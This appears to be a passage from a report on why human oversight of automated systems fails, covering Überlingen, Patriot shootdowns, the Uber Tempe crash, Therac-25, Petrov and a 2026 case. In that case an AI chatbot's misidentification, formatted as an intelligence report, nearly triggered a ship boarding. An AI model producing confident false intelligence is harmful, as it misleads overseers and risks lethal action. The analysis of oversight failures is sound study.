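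The Tupolev's captain received conflicting instructions from air traffic control and TCAS II, and had no clear rule for choosing between them. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. International documents were no clearer. The crew had attended a course on TCAS II but never practised with it in a simulator. BFU believes they would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. The copilot who questioned the descent sat behind the captain's colleague and had no official duties on the flight.

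The controller ordered the descent too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. BFU calculates that he had to give the order at least 67 seconds before the resolution advisories. He was working alone at two screens and on two radio frequencies while a colleague rested. He was also trying to telephone an airport about a delayed Airbus, but the phone system was not working. Maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. His screen did not show what TCAS II had advised, so when the Tupolev began to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

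### Patriot missiles, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found this sequence:

1. Before take-off, ground staff checked the transponder that identifies the Tornado as friendly, and it worked. It later stopped answering, probably because of a power fault, and the cockpit gave no warning.
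2. The Tornado began its descent towards the base. Its flight path now matched the Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.
3. The battery's display showed a missile coming straight at the crew. They queried the transponder and got no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder to check the computer's classification of it as a missile, but this check was hardly independent, because a missing transponder reply was one of the criteria the computer had used. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see wider air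 traffic.

The US Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at identifying false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that real targets were rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If one friendly flight in 10,000 had looked like a missile, there would have been about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board wanted operators to have more control, although it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a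 largely automatic system and operators who trusted it.

The second shootdown, in April, involved more people. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. As with the Nevada seismometers, their agreement was little evidence that they were right unless their errors were independent. The Defense Science Board warns that data on these incidents are often too limited to establish exact causes.

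### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

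| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car begins to slow gradually |
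| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the danger and the operator time to take over, but no sound or light alerted the operator that it had begun. The alert came only when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

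The operator therefore had to notice the danger unaided. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 22 metres to stop with hard braking. A driver who noticed Herzberg at that point could have taken about 2.6 seconds to start braking and still stopped in time. It is less certain that a driver would have seen her that early, because it was dark and human eyes, unlike the car's sensors, depend on lighting.

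The operator of Uber's test car was looking down at a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Some of the Volvo employees on the Swedish test track had also looked away for long periods. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its software was driving, and had not fully replaced them.

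### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or electron beams. It gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *Medical Devices*, a later account of the accidents, notes that there was never an official investigation. The most detailed reconstruction is by Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, who worked from public documents. They describe what happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986:

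1. The operator positioned the patient, left the shielded treatment room and typed in the prescription. She entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, noticed the mistake and quickly corrected it. The software applied the correction to only part of the machine.
2. The screen showed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54". It reported that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of 202.
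3. The machine treated the problem as minor, so she could continue by pressing a single key. She pressed it.
4. The patient had felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. He went to the door and pounded on it.

Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. He died five months later.

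The operator had good reasons to press the key. The centre had treated more than 500 patients with the machine, and its frequent stops had caused nothing worse than delay. *The Operator Interface*, a companion to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the operator's manual did not explain the error codes and that another clinic averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. Her instructors had also told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. In Tyler, the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken, so the operator could not see or hear him.

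Three weeks later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and when she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, she ran into the room instead of pressing the key. But the first burst of radiation had already given him a fatal dose. Working monitors could have spared the first patient a second burst, but no one could have reacted in time to stop the first burst. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but it also had separate electrical circuits that prevented the beam from turning on, so the error only blew fuses.

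People eventually found the fault, once they had time to look for it. After the first Tyler accident, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, immediately took the machine out of service. He and the operator repeated her steps until they found that the error appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

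### Errors that people stopped

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system detected what appeared to be a US missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and decided not to alert his superiors. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov later told interviewers that the system had reported only five missiles, and that he did not expect a real attack to start with so few.

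Petrov had only minutes, but he had a reason independent of the system to doubt the alarm. The Patriot crew might have had a similar reason if their training had stressed how many friendly aircraft were in the sky and how few anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire. Petrov's decision looks better in hindsight, however, because the alarm was false. If the launch had been real, his superiors would have lost much of their time to respond, and nobody knows how many other officers would have made the same decision.

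A more recent case involved AI, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report was false.

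Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The standard format may have made the error harder to catch, because the chatbot's answer looked like the reports officials are used to trusting.

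Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and realised that AI had produced its contents, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Their reason for doing so is not public. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not comment. One source said the chatbot's error was not an isolated incident in the intelligence agencies, so other errors may have gone unnoticed.

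Unlike the Patriot crew, the officials had both the time to check the chatbot's conclusion and the original intelligence to compare it with. A ship moves slowly, and planning a boarding takes time. Human oversight still failed initially, since the analyst and the commanders who first acted on the report had the same opportunity to check and did not catch the error.

Much less is known about the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the same war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data in the US targeting system was the likely cause, and that the role of Maven, the military's AI command-and-control system, is still in question. Without an official finding, it is unclear whether AI caused the error or whether anyone had a real chance to catch it.

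### Five ways oversight failed

The failures fall into five types: too little time, no independent information, conflicting authority, habituation (people stop reacting to a warning they have seen too often) and inattention. Most of the accidents involved more than one.

| Case | Time to act | Independent information | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, controller | Several minutes | Radar, but no sight of the TCAS advisories | Inattention, caused by other work |
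| Überlingen, Tupolev crew | 36 seconds | Two sources that contradicted each other | Conflicting authority |
| Patriot and Tornado | About a minute | Almost none | No independent information |
| Tempe | Up to 5.6 seconds | A view of the road | Inattention |
| Therac-25, first burst | Less than a second | None | Too little time |
| Therac-25, second burst | No fixed limit | None, with both monitors out | Habituation and no independent information |
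| Petrov | Minutes | His knowledge of how an attack would begin | None |
| Chinese ship | Long enough to plan a boarding | The original intelligence | The analyst's failure to check, which others corrected |

Lack of time alone explains only the first burst from the Therac-25. In the other accidents, someone had at least a few seconds in which the right action would have helped, but they were looking elsewhere, had no way to check, or had learned to expect false alarms. The Therac-25 operator had nothing to check before the second burst, so more time would not have helped her.

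The types also call for different remedies. A clear rule about which instruction takes priority could have saved both aircraft at Überlingen, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Better information could have saved the Tornado but would not have addressed the failure at Tempe, where the operator could already see the road through the windscreen. The classification is a judgement made after the event, and some cases could fit other types. For example, the Patriot crew's training to trust the system looks a lot like habituation.

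### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person operating it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's account, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

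Of these accidents, Uber's self-driving car crash in Tempe is the best example of an operator being blamed for a failure she had limited control over. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She did have some control, since she could have watched the road. Her lack of control is clearer in Uber's decision to make her the main safeguard in an emergency without giving her an alert.

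German investigators at the BFU attributed the Überlingen mid-air collision not only to the actions of the controller and the Russian pilots, but also to contradictory rules and the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company. The BFU said its purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* presented the investigation as a verdict on those individuals. A Swiss court later convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers.

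The other two cases do not fit this pattern. US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry focused on the computer's criteria, the training and the missing communications. After an earlier Therac-25 injury in Yakima, Washington, the manufacturer wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused it. This cleared both the machine and the operator, but left other hospitals unaware of the danger.

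Elish's argument is compatible with holding operators responsible in some cases. People who expect to answer for a result may take more care, and an operator who can blame the machine for everything has less reason to watch it. Experiments support this mainly where people can check the advice. Higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, but penalties for errors barely helped in Haduong and Smith's task using hotel reviews, which gave people little to check.

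The threat of punishment might have kept the Tempe operator watching the road, but it could not have given the Patriot crew the information they needed to identify the Tornado as friendly. It can also discourage operators from overriding a system, as Sterz and colleagues warn. Petrov had to risk blame when he dismissed the missile warning.

If responsibility encourages care, it should help most when people have time to act on it. Uber's managers had nearly five months to reconsider their decision to put a single operator in each car, and Skyguide's managers had tolerated one-controller night shifts for years.
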